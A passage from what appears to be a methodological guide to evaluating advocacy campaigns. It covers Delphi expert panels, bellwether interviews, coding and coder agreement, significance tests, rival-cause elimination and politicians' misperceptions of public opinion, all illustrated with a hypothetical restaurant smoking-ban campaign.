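An error in the file can also mislead the whole panel in the same direction, so someone outside the campaign should write it, and a supporter and an opponent of the ban should check it for omissions. If the evaluator wants to use the panel to check the bellwether interviews, the file must leave out the interview results. Otherwise the panelists may repeat what the bellwethers said, and the evaluator will mistake this for independent confirmation.

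### Running three rounds

ROMPER uses two rounds of rating with a discussion between them. Grant and Smart first defined the policies precisely, then recruited advocates, people with lived experience, healthcare and social service workers, policymakers and researchers. They aimed for 20 to 40 people per panel. To limit the work, they ran two panels at once, with no members in common. One rated the policies' effectiveness, and the other rated how acceptable, feasible, affordable and equitable they were.

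1. **First rating.** Panellists score every item independently and can explain their scores.
2. **Feedback and discussion.** Each panellist sees a chart of all the scores, the median, their own score and a summary of the comments. They then discuss the results anonymously on an online board, where a moderator draws out points of disagreement.
3. **Second rating.** Panellists score all the items again, independently.

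Each round took panellists about an hour and stayed open for one to three weeks. Those who completed all three rounds received $300. In one pair of panels, 21 of the 23 people who rated effectiveness in the first round completed the third, as did 19 of the 21 on the other panel. At the same rates, a 30-person panel on smoking would take about 90 hours of panellists' time and cost $9,000 in payments, before staff costs.

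In a survey of ROMPER panellists, 77 percent agreed at least slightly that taking part had been satisfying, but 62 percent agreed that it took a lot of effort and 59 percent that the discussion round was tedious. An evaluator who asks about five items instead of a long list of policies should place less of a burden on panellists.

Grant and Smart call their method validated. They tested whether they could recruit and keep panellists, whether the ratings were internally consistent and what the panellists thought of the process. They did not compare the ratings with the policies' later effects, so their results show that the procedure is workable but not that the ratings are correct.

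Events that occur during a panel can also affect its ratings. The COVID-19 lockdowns and the resulting changes to rules on remote healthcare influenced expert ratings of some opioid policies. If the health committee holds a hearing on the smoking ban during a panel about the previous year, the second ratings may partly reflect the hearing. The items should state the period they cover, and the report should give the dates of each round.

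### Fixing the rules in advance

An evaluator who chooses the definition of consensus after seeing the ratings can usually find one that gives the desired answer. Khodyakov and colleagues describe how members of their team tested five broad types of consensus measure. Depending on the measure, the panel had reached consensus on almost every question or on none.

The number of points on the rating scale also affects how much consensus a panel reaches, but not predictably. Khodyakov and colleagues expect scales with fewer points to produce consensus more easily. However, the review *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* cites a comparison in which a nine-point scale produced the most consensus and a five-point scale with a 75 percent cut-off produced the least. A statement such as "80 percent of experts agreed" therefore means little unless the reader knows the scale and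 the rule used to define consensus.

Before the first round, the evaluator should write down the following and, ideally, register them publicly:

- **When to stop.** Khodyakov and colleagues recommend a fixed number of rounds. If the panel continues until it agrees, dissenters may change their scores just to finish. Two rounds of rating are normally enough, since most changes of opinion come in the second round, according to *BARD* (2020), a paper on a related technique.
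- **What counts as consensus.** This includes the formula, the cut-off and how the software calculates percentiles.
- **What to do about missing scores.** Grant and Smart checked whether their results held when they filled in missing final scores with the same people's first-round scores.
- **Whether statements can change.** Rewording an item between rounds makes the two sets of scores hard to compare.
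- **Whether everyone counts equally.** Khodyakov and colleagues advise against weighting without evidence that it helps, and cite research in which weighting by self-rated confidence made results less accurate.

The finding on weighting is also a reason to be cautious about confidence-weighted policymaker ratings, although those confidence scores may be less vulnerable because they depend on the source of the information.

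### RAND's test for disagreement

Grant and Smart used a test from the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, a variant of Delphi that researchers developed to judge medical procedures. It compares the spread of the middle scores with a threshold:

Spread = 70th percentile − 30th percentile

Midpoint = (30th percentile + 70th percentile) ÷ 2

Threshold = 2.35 + 1.5 × distance between the midpoint and 5

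The panel disagrees if the spread is larger than the threshold. Otherwise, the median is the panel's answer. On the scale for the smoking study, 1 to 3 would mean a fall, 4 to 6 little or no change, and 7 to 9 a rise.

The threshold is lowest when the scores centre on 5, because a wide spread there usually means some people chose the bottom of the scale and others the top. Under an older rule, a panel of nine was in disagreement if it gave at least three scores of 1 to 3 and at least three of 7 to 9. The formula's developers chose its constants to match that rule as closely as possible while allowing for panels of any size.

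Here are invented scores from nine panellists for three of the smoking items, in ascending order. With nine scores, the 30th percentile lies between the third and fourth, and the 70th between the sixth and seventh.

| | Committee's attention | Other legislators' attention | Danger to waiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 |
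| Median | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 30th and 70th percentiles | 7 and 8 | 3 and 7 | 5 and 8 |
| Spread | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Midpoint | 7.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Threshold | 2.35 + 1.5 × 2.5 = 6.1 | 2.35 + 1.5 × 0 = 2.35 | 2.35 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.6 |
| Result | No disagreement: it rose | Disagreement | No disagreement: it rose |

The test is most useful for the second item. Four panellists believed that other legislators' attention had fallen, four that it had risen, and only one that it had not changed. An evaluator who looked only at the median of 5 would report no change. The evaluator should find out why the panel split, perhaps by checking whether the two groups had different chambers in mind.

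The third item counts as a rise without disagreement under this test, even though one panellist gave it a 3 and another a 9. The same spread of 3 would have exceeded the threshold if it had centred on 5. "No disagreement" is therefore a weaker finding than agreement, and readers should see all the scores.

Grant and Smart's article gives the formula as 5 minus the midpoint, without the instruction to ignore a minus sign. An evaluator who copied that version would get a threshold of 2.35 − 3.75 = −1.4 for the scores on the committee's attention. Any spread is larger than that, so the evaluator would find disagreement even though these scores show the closest agreement of the three sets.

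### Consensus Delphi and policy Delphi

Organisers of the original form of Delphi seek consensus and expect the spread of answers to narrow. A policy Delphi is designed to reveal opposing positions and the reasons for them. Its organisers recruit up to about 50 people with conflicting and even extreme views. They usually begin with open questions and turn the answers into statements for the panel to rate. In later rounds, panellists can propose new statements or better wording.

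A consensus panel with a fixed number of rounds suits the question of whether legislators paid more attention to smoking, because people on both sides could accept the same answer. If they don't, the disagreement test will show it.

A policy Delphi is the better choice for contested questions of influence. Supporters of the ban want credit for the health committee's hearing, while its opponents may prefer to say that the chair would have held one anyway. If the evaluator pushes such a group towards a single number, the result will mostly depend on how many panelists each side has.

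The evaluator could instead ask an open question, such as "Why did the chair agree to a hearing?" Suppose the panel suggests the campaign's briefing, the restaurant workers' letter, the neighbouring state's ban and the chair's hopes of running for governor. Everyone then rates how much each factor mattered, and the evaluator reports the median ratings separately for supporters, opponents and people with no stake, such as reporters. The briefing's median might be 8 among supporters, 3 among opponents and 5 among reporters.

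The disagreement is itself a finding, and the list of explanations is probably even more useful. The evaluator can check each explanation against the dated sequence of events from the debriefs, and may discover, for example, that the chair scheduled the hearing before the briefing. Even an opponent who credits the campaign may be exaggerating its power in order to alarm restaurant owners into donating.

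### More accurate or only more alike?

Panellists' answers tend to converge between rounds, which looks like progress. But convergence can happen without any gain in accuracy. Suppose 24 legislators mentioned the smoking ban in floor speeches this year, and five panellists estimate the number:

| | Estimates | Median | Range | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 40 | 40 | 16 |
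| Second round | 35, 38, 40, 42, 45 | 40 | 10 | 16 |

The panel now seems much more certain, but its estimate is just as far from the truth as before. The panellist whose estimate of 20 was the closest has moved further away.

Early evidence suggested that real panels do better than this. In experiments that RAND published in 1969, feedback between rounds made groups' estimates more accurate. How much people changed their estimates depended on their distance from the true answer as well as from the group's median, so they were not simply conforming. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, also reports that Delphi groups forecast more accurately than groups using unstructured methods.

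However, comparing Delphi with unstructured methods doesn't show whether the later rounds help. Averaging independent answers cancels out some random errors, so a Delphi panel could outperform a committee because of its first round alone.

The 2023 experiment by Bolger and colleagues tested the effect of feedback more directly. They recruited 252 people online and asked them ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, including whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Participants gave an answer, a reason and a level of confidence. They then saw between 6 and 18 answers, with reasons, that the researchers had collected earlier from other people. In every case, two-thirds of these answers contradicted the participant's own. Participants could then revise their answers.

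Participants rarely changed their answers, revising only slightly more than one in ten even in the conditions with the most movement. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced, so there was no net gain in accuracy, and on one question changes for the worse clearly outnumbered changes for the better. There was room for improvement, since on nine of the ten questions between 20 and 50 percent of first answers were wrong. Neither the number of answers participants saw nor the variety of reasons affected accuracy.

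The experiment is a harsh test of Delphi. In a real panel where most people are right, only those who are wrong see a majority against them. Here, everyone faced an opposing majority, so its size gave them no clue to the truth and only the arguments could help. The participants were also not experts, and a yes-or-no answer can't shift slightly as a score from 1 to 9 can. Bolger and colleagues note that opinions change much more in real Delphi studies, and they don't conclude that the method is useless. But their results suggest that exchanging written reasons is not enough to make people more accurate.

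Panellists' own impressions can't show whether discussion makes their ratings more accurate. In the ROMPER survey, 84 percent of respondents agreed at least slightly that the discussion had influenced their final ratings, but it could have misled them.

An evaluator should keep the scores from both rounds and report them side by side. It also helps to include three or four questions whose answers the evaluator can look up but the panellists probably don't know, such as the number of legislators who mentioned the ban in floor speeches. The evaluator should leave these answers out of the evidence file and not reveal them between rounds. If the panel's errors on these questions shrink in the second round, the evaluator has some reason to prefer its final scores on the other questions. If the spread shrinks but the errors don't, the first-round scores are the better guide to how much the panellists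 really disagree.

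## Deciding whether salience or framing shifted

A Delphi panel gives the evaluator an opinion about whether attention rose. Two waves of bellwether interviews allow a more direct comparison because they record what well-placed people said at two times. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator turns both sets of transcripts into counts by the same rules. The evaluator then has to judge whether chance or a changed sample could explain the difference, and then what else might have caused it.

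### Counting mentions and ranks

The basic measure of salience is the share of respondents who name the issue unprompted among their top three. For each transcript, a coder records whether the respondent did so.

Evaluators need a rule for counting borderline answers. In the smoking study, one respondent might say "public health" and, when asked what that means, add "obesity, smoking, that sort of thing". Another might say "tobacco taxes". A third might say "rules on small businesses" and give restaurant smoking as the example. A strict rule would count only the third answer, and a loose one would count all three. Either is defensible, but with 40 respondents, each answer changes the result by 2.5 percentage points, so an evaluator who changed the rule between waves could accidentally create a sizeable shift.

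The interviewer can ask respondents to rank their three issues by importance, since the first one that comes to mind may not be the one they think is most important. The evaluator can also rank all the issues by how many people named them. Lawrence Jacobs, a political scientist, made a similar ranking when he evaluated Health Track, a campaign for a US network to monitor chronic disease and exposure to pollution. *Evaluating Communication Campaigns* (DeMilto, 2008) reports that the proposed network was the fourth most widely discussed environmental health issue in federal deliberations.

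A ranking like this depends on how coders group the issues. Smoking might rank above hospital bills, insurance and drug prices if coders count them as three separate issues, but below "health costs" if they combine the three. The evaluator should therefore use the same list of issues in both waves.

### A codebook for framing

Framing is harder to count because people describe the same idea in many ways. A codebook lists the descriptions coders should look for and explains what qualifies. The codebook below, for the smoking study, covers the problem, its cause and the remedy.

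| Part of the frame | Codes | Rule for a borderline answer |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Danger to waiters; danger to diners; cost of treating lung disease; lost trade for restaurants; loss of personal freedom; other | "It's bad for people's health" goes under "other" unless the respondent says whose health |
| Cause | Smokers; owners who allow smoking; lack of a state law; campaigners who exaggerate the danger; other | "Nobody stops it" counts as lack of a state law only if the respondent mentions the state |
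| Remedy | Statewide ban; separate smoking rooms; leaving the choice to owners; no action; other | Describing a ban does not count unless the respondent presents it as a solution |

Coders should mark every code as present or absent, because one person may use several. The evaluator can then tell whether a new argument replaced an old one or was added to it. It also helps to code support separately from framing, as Jacobs did for congressional hearings and government reports.

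An interviewer can prompt a respondent to use a particular frame as easily as to mention an issue. A question about "proposals to ban smoking in restaurants" already includes the remedy, so a later mention of a ban is weak evidence of how the respondent frames the issue. Asking "What have you heard about smoking in restaurants?" first gives respondents a chance to suggest a remedy themselves.

Coffman and Reed recommend checking whether bellwethers repeat the advocates' own messages. This works best for distinctive messages. A bellwether could have picked up "smoke harms waiters" from many sources, but if the campaign had invented a comparison between a waiter's shift and a number of cigarettes, a bellwether who repeated it probably got it from the campaign, perhaps indirectly.

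The evaluator should finish the codebook before the second wave, because someone who has already read the new transcripts will be tempted to write definitions that fit whatever seems new in them. If an unexpected frame appears, such as a comparison with vaping, the evaluator can add a code for it, provided the coders also apply it to the first wave.

Ideally, the same people code both waves together, in a random order and with the dates removed. Coders who know which interviews took place after the campaign may find the change they expect. They will still be able to date some transcripts, because respondents mention elections and other news.

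### Checking that coders agree

Two coders should read every transcript independently, or at least a good share of them. Suppose they look for the "danger to waiters" code in 40 transcripts:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 12 | 3 |
| **First coder: no** | 3 | 22 |

The two coders agree on 34 of the 40, or 85 percent. They would agree on some by chance even if neither had read the transcripts. Each coder says yes 15 times out of 40, or 37.5 percent of the time. If they said yes at random at that rate, they would both say yes in 14 percent of cases (0.375 × 0.375) and both say no in 39 percent (0.625 × 0.625), so they would agree in 53 percent of cases.

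Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) = 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat values above about 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong, but these cut-offs are only conventions.

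Kappa is most useful for rare codes, where percentage agreement can be misleading. For example, two coders might both find a frame in 2 of 40 transcripts, both find none in 34, and each find it alone in 2 of the other 4. They would agree on 90 percent of the transcripts, mostly that the frame was absent, but kappa would be only 0.44.

Even with a kappa of 0.68, the share of respondents who used the "danger to waiters" frame could be anywhere from 30 to 45 percent (12 to 18 people), depending on how the coders settle their six disagreements. That range is as wide as many of the shifts an evaluator might hope to find. The coders should discuss the six disagreements, clarify the rule that caused them, and then recode all the transcripts from both waves with the new rule.

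### Is the difference larger than chance would produce?

Suppose 8 of 40 respondents name smoking unprompted in the first wave and 14 of 40 do so in the second, and that the evaluator interviewed different people each time. The share has risen from 20 to 35 percent, or 15 points. The uncertainty in that figure depends on the standard error:

Standard error = √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40) = 0.098

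95% interval = 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.098, or about −4 to +34 points

The data are therefore compatible with both a large rise and no rise. If two fewer people had named smoking in the first wave, for a total of 6, the interval would be about 2 to 38 points, which excludes zero, and the evaluation could have reported a rise.

The calculation changes if the evaluator interviews the same 40 people twice. People who give the same answer both times provide no evidence of change, so the test compares only those who started naming smoking ("gains") with those who stopped ("losses"). If the salience of smoking had not changed, gains and losses would be equally likely.

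| Same 40 people | First wave | Second wave | Gains | Losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 8 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Case B | 8 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if nothing had changed. Six gains and no losses is like tossing six heads in a row, a 1 in 64 chance. Doubling this to allow for six tails gives 0.03. Nine gains and three losses produce the same totals but are much weaker evidence, because people moved in both directions. The evaluator therefore needs to record who said what in each wave, not just the totals.

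Evaluators should work out the sample size before the first wave. With separate samples, a common formula for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 35 percent is:

People per wave = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.15² = about 135

Other versions of the formula give up to about 140. With 40 people per wave, the chance of detecting this rise is only about one in three, and the evaluator could reliably detect only a much larger rise, to about 50 percent. Few advocacy evaluations could afford 270 interviews, and a small state may not have 135 people who qualify as bellwethers. A study of the usual size will therefore miss most moderate shifts, so a finding of no significant change should not be reported as evidence that nothing changed.

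These calculations assume that the evaluator drew respondents at random from a larger group. Bellwether evaluators instead pick people by hand and interview those who agree, which the interval doesn't account for. If the second wave included more people interested in health, adding another hundred chosen the same way would make the evaluator more confident in a wrong answer. Respondents also talk to each other and read the same newspapers, so 40 answers may contain less information than the formula assumes. But if the 40 include most of the state's committee chairs and political editors, chance differences in who was selected matter less than the formula implies.

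The tests are still useful for screening out differences that chance could easily produce even under these simple assumptions. The evaluator shouldn't call such a difference a rise. A difference that passes still needs the other checks below.

### Changed samples and repeated interviews

The 30 local respondents added to the second wave of the California preschool study could have created a false rise as easily as a false fall. Suppose 8 of the 40 state-level respondents named preschool in both years, and 16 of the 30 local ones named it in 2008, perhaps because they dealt with school boards. The overall share would rise from 20 to 34 percent, almost the same as the 15-point rise in the smoking study.

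A change in the mix of respondents is harder to spot when the total number stays the same. Suppose 40 percent of connected bellwethers and 10 percent of unconnected ones name smoking in both waves. If the first wave has 20 of each, 10 people name it. If the second has 30 connected and 10 unconnected, 13 people do, even though the rate within each group is the same. The evaluator can avoid mistaking this increase for a shift in salience by comparing each group with itself across waves, or by weighting the second wave to match the mix in the first.

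Interviewing the same people again can make a small shift easier to detect, but some of them will remember the topic. If one of the six gains in Case A came from someone who remembered it, excluding that person would raise the p-value from 0.03 to 0.06.

Mixing new and returning respondents can reveal only a large effect of this kind. If 9 of 20 returning respondents and 5 of 20 new ones named smoking, the 20-point gap could easily be due to chance.

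For most studies, it is probably best to measure salience with new people from the same list of offices and to re-interview a smaller group about framing. Knowing the topic does less damage to questions about framing, since the interviewer has usually named the issue before asking them. Returning respondents can also explain why they now describe the issue differently. The evaluator should keep their unprompted mentions out of the main count.

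### Comparison issues

Once a shift looks real, the evaluator has to check whether it was limited to the campaign's issue. Suppose mentions of smoking rose from 8 of 40 to 14 of 40, while mentions of rental housing, which the campaign did not address, rose from 12 to 13. Smoking gained 15 percentage points and housing gained 2.5, a difference of 12.5.

The choice of comparison issue can determine the answer. If the evaluator had used childhood vaccination, and mentions of it had risen from 5 to 10, smoking would have gained only 2.5 points more than vaccination. That would suggest public health in general had become more prominent. It is therefore best to choose two comparison issues before the first wave, one from the same field and one from outside it. The one from the same field should not be so close to the campaign's issue that the campaign might affect attention to it, as a campaign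 on restaurant smoking might affect attention to vaping.

Questions about the top three issues limit each respondent to three answers, so if smoking gains six mentions, other issues must together lose six. A comparison issue may fall only because smoking displaced it, which would make smoking's relative gain look too large. Interviewers can avoid this by asking respondents to rate separately how much attention each issue receives, but this question has to come late in the interview because it names the issues and could influence answers to any open questions that follow.

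Jacobs's evaluation of Health Track shows the value of comparing a proposal's news coverage with coverage of its whole field. Coverage of the campaign's proposal doubled between 1999 and 2000, but coverage of environmental health as a whole rose by 60 percent, so the proposal's coverage relative to the field rose by only a quarter (2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25). This comparison could understate the campaign's effect, though, if the campaign helped raise coverage of the whole field.

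An evaluator could also compare places, by interviewing people in a similar state that had no campaign. At the conference DeMilto summarised, the communication researcher Robert Hornik warned about this approach. In a trial of an anti-smoking campaign, 18 percent of heavy smokers quit in the 11 cities with the campaign and 18.7 percent in the 11 without it. The organisers had given up national media to keep the comparison cities unexposed, so the trial tested a weaker campaign than they might otherwise have run. Advocates are unlikely to accept such a restriction during a legislative fight.

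### Lining up the dates

Another way to investigate a shift is to compare its timing with that of the campaign's activities. Mathematica did this for KidsWell, a campaign for children's health insurance that The Atlantic Philanthropies funded in seven states. *Aiming High* (Dunleavy Hoag, Lipson and Peebles, 2016) explains that the evaluators recorded advocates' activities by state, month, type and policy topic. They compared these dates with those of policy wins, using independent sources as well as the advocates' reports.

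This comparison is too easy to pass when a campaign is busy. Foster and colleagues report that KidsWell's lead grantees carried out 822 activities in three years, an average of 117 per state. At more than three a month in each state, almost any policy win would have come within a month of some activity. They therefore recommend concentrating on activities closely connected to policy, such as important meetings with policymakers or major media events, and leaving out routine coalition meetings.

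It is also hard to know how long an activity takes to produce a result. Advocates in one KidsWell state told the evaluators that most policies there took two years to adopt, with the first year spent introducing the idea and building support. An activity shortly before the vote might have mattered less than one 18 months earlier. Both articles acknowledge that timing alone doesn't prove influence, and the evaluators combined evidence on timing with interviews in which policy leaders discussed the advocates' role and other factors.

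Because bellwether interviews can't date a shift precisely, the evaluator of the smoking study might also count the public statements legislators made about restaurant smoking each month. Suppose the campaign's advertisements began in September, the neighbouring state passed its ban in February, and the chef died in May. Legislators made about two statements a month until February and about seven a month from March. The chef's death can't have started the rise, because it came two months after the rise began. The neighbouring state's ban is a plausible cause, because it passed just before the rise. The advertisements could have started the rise only if they took half a year to have an effect.

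### Working through rival causes

*Advocacy Impact Evaluation* (Patton, 2008) describes a more systematic way to decide among explanations like these. Patton's evaluation of the campaign to influence a US Supreme Court decision used what the evaluator Michael Scriven calls the General Elimination Method. The evaluator starts with a known result and a known campaign, lists other possible causes of the result, and looks for evidence that would rule each one out. Scriven borrowed part of the idea from detective work, in which a criminal's characteristic methods can connect several crimes. A campaign may likewise leave traces that nothing else would, such as the cigarette comparison in the smoking study.

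Patton considered two main rival explanations. The first was that the justices decided entirely on the law and their existing dispositions, so no outside influence mattered. The second was that other outside influences mattered more than the campaign. He interviewed lawyers who had argued each side of the case, and kept collecting evidence until new sources added nothing. He concluded that the balance of evidence supported neither explanation.

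Outsiders can't check this conclusion. The justices deliberate in private, so nobody could ask them what had changed their minds. The campaign had also chosen to keep a low profile, and its members feared publicity would provoke opposition, so Patton and the funders agreed to keep the full report confidential. His article explains the method well but contains almost none of the evidence that led him to reject the two rival explanations.

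Here is how the method might work for the rise from 8 to 14 mentions of smoking:

| Possible cause | What the evaluator would expect to see | What the evaluator finds |
|---|---|---|
| A different mix of respondents | No rise within each group | Mentions rose among both connected and unconnected bellwethers |
| More concern about health in general | Other health issues rise too | Vaccination rose only from 5 mentions to 6 |
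| The chef's death | Legislators' statements increase after May, and respondents bring up the chef | The increase began in March, and 2 of the 14 brought up the chef |
| The neighbouring state's ban | Statements increase after February, and respondents bring up the ban | The increase began in March, and 9 of the 14 brought up the ban |
| The campaign | Respondents repeat its distinctive messages | 6 of the 14 used the cigarette comparison, 4 of them unconnected |

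The evaluator can reject the first three as the main cause, but not the last two, which could both be true. The neighbouring ban may have brought the issue to people's attention, and the campaign may have given them a way to talk about it. The claim that the campaign affected framing is therefore better supported than the claim that it raised salience.

Elimination can only rule out explanations that somebody has thought of. The client is badly placed to list them, so the evaluator should ask the campaign's opponents and a few unconnected bellwethers what they think happened. Before naming the campaign, it also helps to ask policymakers an open question about what influenced them. Foster and colleagues used both open questions about advocates in general and closed questions about particular groups. They stress that respondents must see the interviewer as independent.

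### Does advocacy evaluation need metrics or judgement?

The numbers in the table above depend on judgement about which rivals to include and how to weigh the findings. In 2011, the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy analyst Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that advocacy evaluation is mainly a matter of judgement. They called it a craft that depends on knowing the politics and having the trust of the people involved, and compared a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst who pieces together unreliable sources.

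Teles and Schmitt started from how unpredictable politics is. American campaigners for health insurance reform and for limits on carbon emissions used similar strategies for years, with large budgets and broad coalitions. Congress passed the health law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They thought the difference might have been mostly luck. Opponents also adapt, so a tactic that worked once may fail the next time. Interim successes can mislead too, because an early win may alert the opposition, and a small reform may let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem. Teles and Schmitt concluded that funders should judge organisations over many years, and their grants as a whole set, instead of judging individual campaigns.

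Several evaluators replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that May. David Devlin-Foltz agreed that evaluators can rarely establish exactly who caused a change, but said they can still help advocates learn. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer objected that the essay had ignored a decade of work on tools designed for advocacy. Teles and Schmitt answered that these tools often disguise judgement as rigour. One planning guide offered 43 activities, outcomes and impacts for evaluators to choose from freely, and Teles and Schmitt saw that choice as the real evaluation. They also complained that most tools track progress and neglect the forces working against it. This was partly true. When someone at the 2007 conference asked Coffman whether her evaluations examined opponents' advocacy, she said they had not yet, but she expected they would.

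Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King of the Walton Family Foundation made a stronger case for metrics in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Teles and Schmitt had cited the foundation as an example of a funder that judged organisations. The three staff members said it had assessed scores of advocacy grants against measures agreed in advance. Each measure specifies who will change, what will change, by when and by how much, and how anyone will know. This is good practice for a bellwether study too. The smoking campaign, for example, could predict that unprompted mentions by unconnected bellwethers would rise from 20 to at least 35 percent by the second wave.

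Their main example is less convincing. The foundation funded reports on teacher quality and measured success partly by media coverage and downloads. The US education secretary also cited the reports publicly. This shows that the reports reached people, including the secretary, but not that they changed anybody's mind. In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles called downloads a "vanity metric". He added that he was "not a complete measurement nihilist" and that he objected mainly to donors turning a group's own measures into an audit.

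The best reply to Teles and Schmitt is that if politics is as chaotic as they say, experienced evaluators have had little chance to learn from it. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that experts develop reliable intuition only where events are regular enough to predict and they have had long practice at learning the patterns. Someone who has just won with a publicity campaign, for instance, may overrate publicity the next time. *Assessing Advocacy* presents a framework in which funders score nine conditions for a successful campaign, such as an open political opportunity and powerful supporters inside government. The numerical estimates have large margins of error, but scoring every condition at least makes funders consider the ones they would otherwise forget.

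Mathematica's work in Texas suggests that neither approach is enough on its own. Advocates there won support for expanding Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, from groups as different as churches and chambers of commerce. They presented expansion as good for the economy, a framing that seemed to help in other states, but Texas did not expand the programme. That result alone would have suggested a poor campaign. Foster and colleagues had collected enough data on the advocates' work to conclude that the campaign was sound and that elected officials were treating the decision as purely political. Their conclusion was a judgement, but a reader could ask to see the data behind it.

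Teles and Schmitt's criticism therefore applies more to claims about causes than to counts of what people said. An evaluator can establish that the number of people naming smoking rose from 8 to 14 without special political insight, but needs it to judge whether the campaign deserves credit and whether the extra attention will help or only provoke opposition from the restaurant lobby. The evaluator can make those judgements easier to check by writing down, before the second wave, which results would count against the campaign.

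## How accurate informed insiders are

Bellwethers may be wrong, so an evaluator who correctly counts that 14 of 40 named restaurant smoking may still misjudge the legislature. How likely bellwethers are to be wrong depends on what the evaluator asked them. Interviews, ratings and panels all mix three tasks, and the evidence on insiders' accuracy differs for each task.

| Task | Example from the smoking study | What could check the answer |
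|---|---|---|
| Report | Which issues are legislators spending time on? | Hearings, bills, speeches and office records |
| Perception | Do most people in the state want a ban? | A poll |
| Forecast | Will the state adopt a ban within five years? | Waiting five years |

### Reports of what legislators attend to

Some insiders can directly observe which issues get attention. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) interviewed 18 chiefs of staff and legislative directors, senior aides who advise members of the US Congress on policy. The aides said that offices generally log every call, email and letter in a database that staff can sort by issue, and described weekly meetings where the member sets priorities and staff go over the issues constituents have raised most. An aide who names the office's top issues is reporting what happened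 in those meetings, while a newspaper editor or a lobbyist for another cause has to infer more.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also surveyed senior aides about what shaped their advice to their own member, such as constituents' letters or information from unions. As a check, they asked the aides which considerations other offices had used when trying to persuade them. The two sets of answers were strongly related. This is mildly reassuring about insiders' reports of their colleagues, but the same people answered both questions, so a misunderstanding that affected both answers would have produced the same agreement.

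A better check would compare insiders' reports with hearings, bills and speeches from the same months. The months need to match because Kingdon's interviews showed that an issue can be prominent one summer and not the next. Even then, a mismatch would be hard to interpret. If bellwethers name restaurant smoking but the legislature has held no hearings on it, they may be wrong, or they may know about private negotiations. The case for trusting their reports therefore rests more on their access than on measured accuracy.

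Insiders' memories are also selective. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Kristina Miler, who asked members of Congress and their staff which groups had been important to them in past policy debates. They were more likely to mention groups with ample resources, such as businesses. Answers to an open-ended question about the top three issues have a similar weakness, because a well-funded campaign may come to mind more easily than a problem that three committee chairs are quietly working on. Counting only unprompted mentions keeps the interviewer from suggesting an answer, but lobbyists can still influence which issues people recall.

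The evaluator can reduce this problem by asking for a recent example of a legislator spending time on each issue the respondent names. "The health chair's staff asked us for figures last week" is better evidence than "everyone's talking about it".

### Perceptions of what the public wants

Bellwethers often volunteer opinions about voters, for instance that the public would never accept a smoking ban. These deserve much less trust.

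*Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) analysed 11,803 estimates of constituents' opinions from surveys of American politicians in 2012 and 2014. In the main survey, about 1,800 candidates for state legislatures, many of them sitting members, estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with particular policies. About one in five invited candidates took part. Broockman and Skovron compared the estimates with a national survey of 56,200 people that used almost identical wording. The table shows five of the seven policies.

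| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| A ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Letting police question suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% |
| Letting employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |

On average, politicians overestimated how conservative their districts were on all seven issues. Republicans made larger errors, but Democrats also overestimated, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation. The results changed little when the estimates were compared with the opinions of voters alone.

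Politicians whose districts were more supportive of a policy tended to give higher estimates of support, but on average they underestimated support for liberal policies and overestimated it for conservative ones. Individual answers varied widely, but as a group the estimates could still indicate where support was higher, despite being biased about its level.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues put similar questions to senior congressional aides in August 2016 and received 101 responses from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 percent. Of these aides, 91 percent underestimated their constituents' support for background checks, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

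The aides were also poor at recognising differences between places. Their estimates of support for background checks ranged from 0 to 100 percent, while actual support ranged only from 73 to 95 percent. Within each party, their estimates were mostly unrelated to actual opinion. Broockman and Skovron, in a larger study, found a much stronger relationship. With about 50 aides per party, the congressional survey could easily have missed a weak relationship.

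The aides' error does not seem to come from thinking only of their member's supporters. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues checked this in their interviews, and all 18 aides had understood that the question was about everyone in the district. The error also occurs outside the United States. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues later surveyed politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and found that most overestimated how conservative the public was.

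### Judging colleagues is a different task

These studies don't show that insiders misjudge legislators. A state legislature might have 120 members, who vote in public and talk to each other every week, whereas a district has many thousands of residents, most of whom never contact their representative. An insider who misjudges a committee chair will often find out at the next vote, but may never learn of a mistake about the district. But legislators have more reason than voters to hide their views, especially from a lobbyist.

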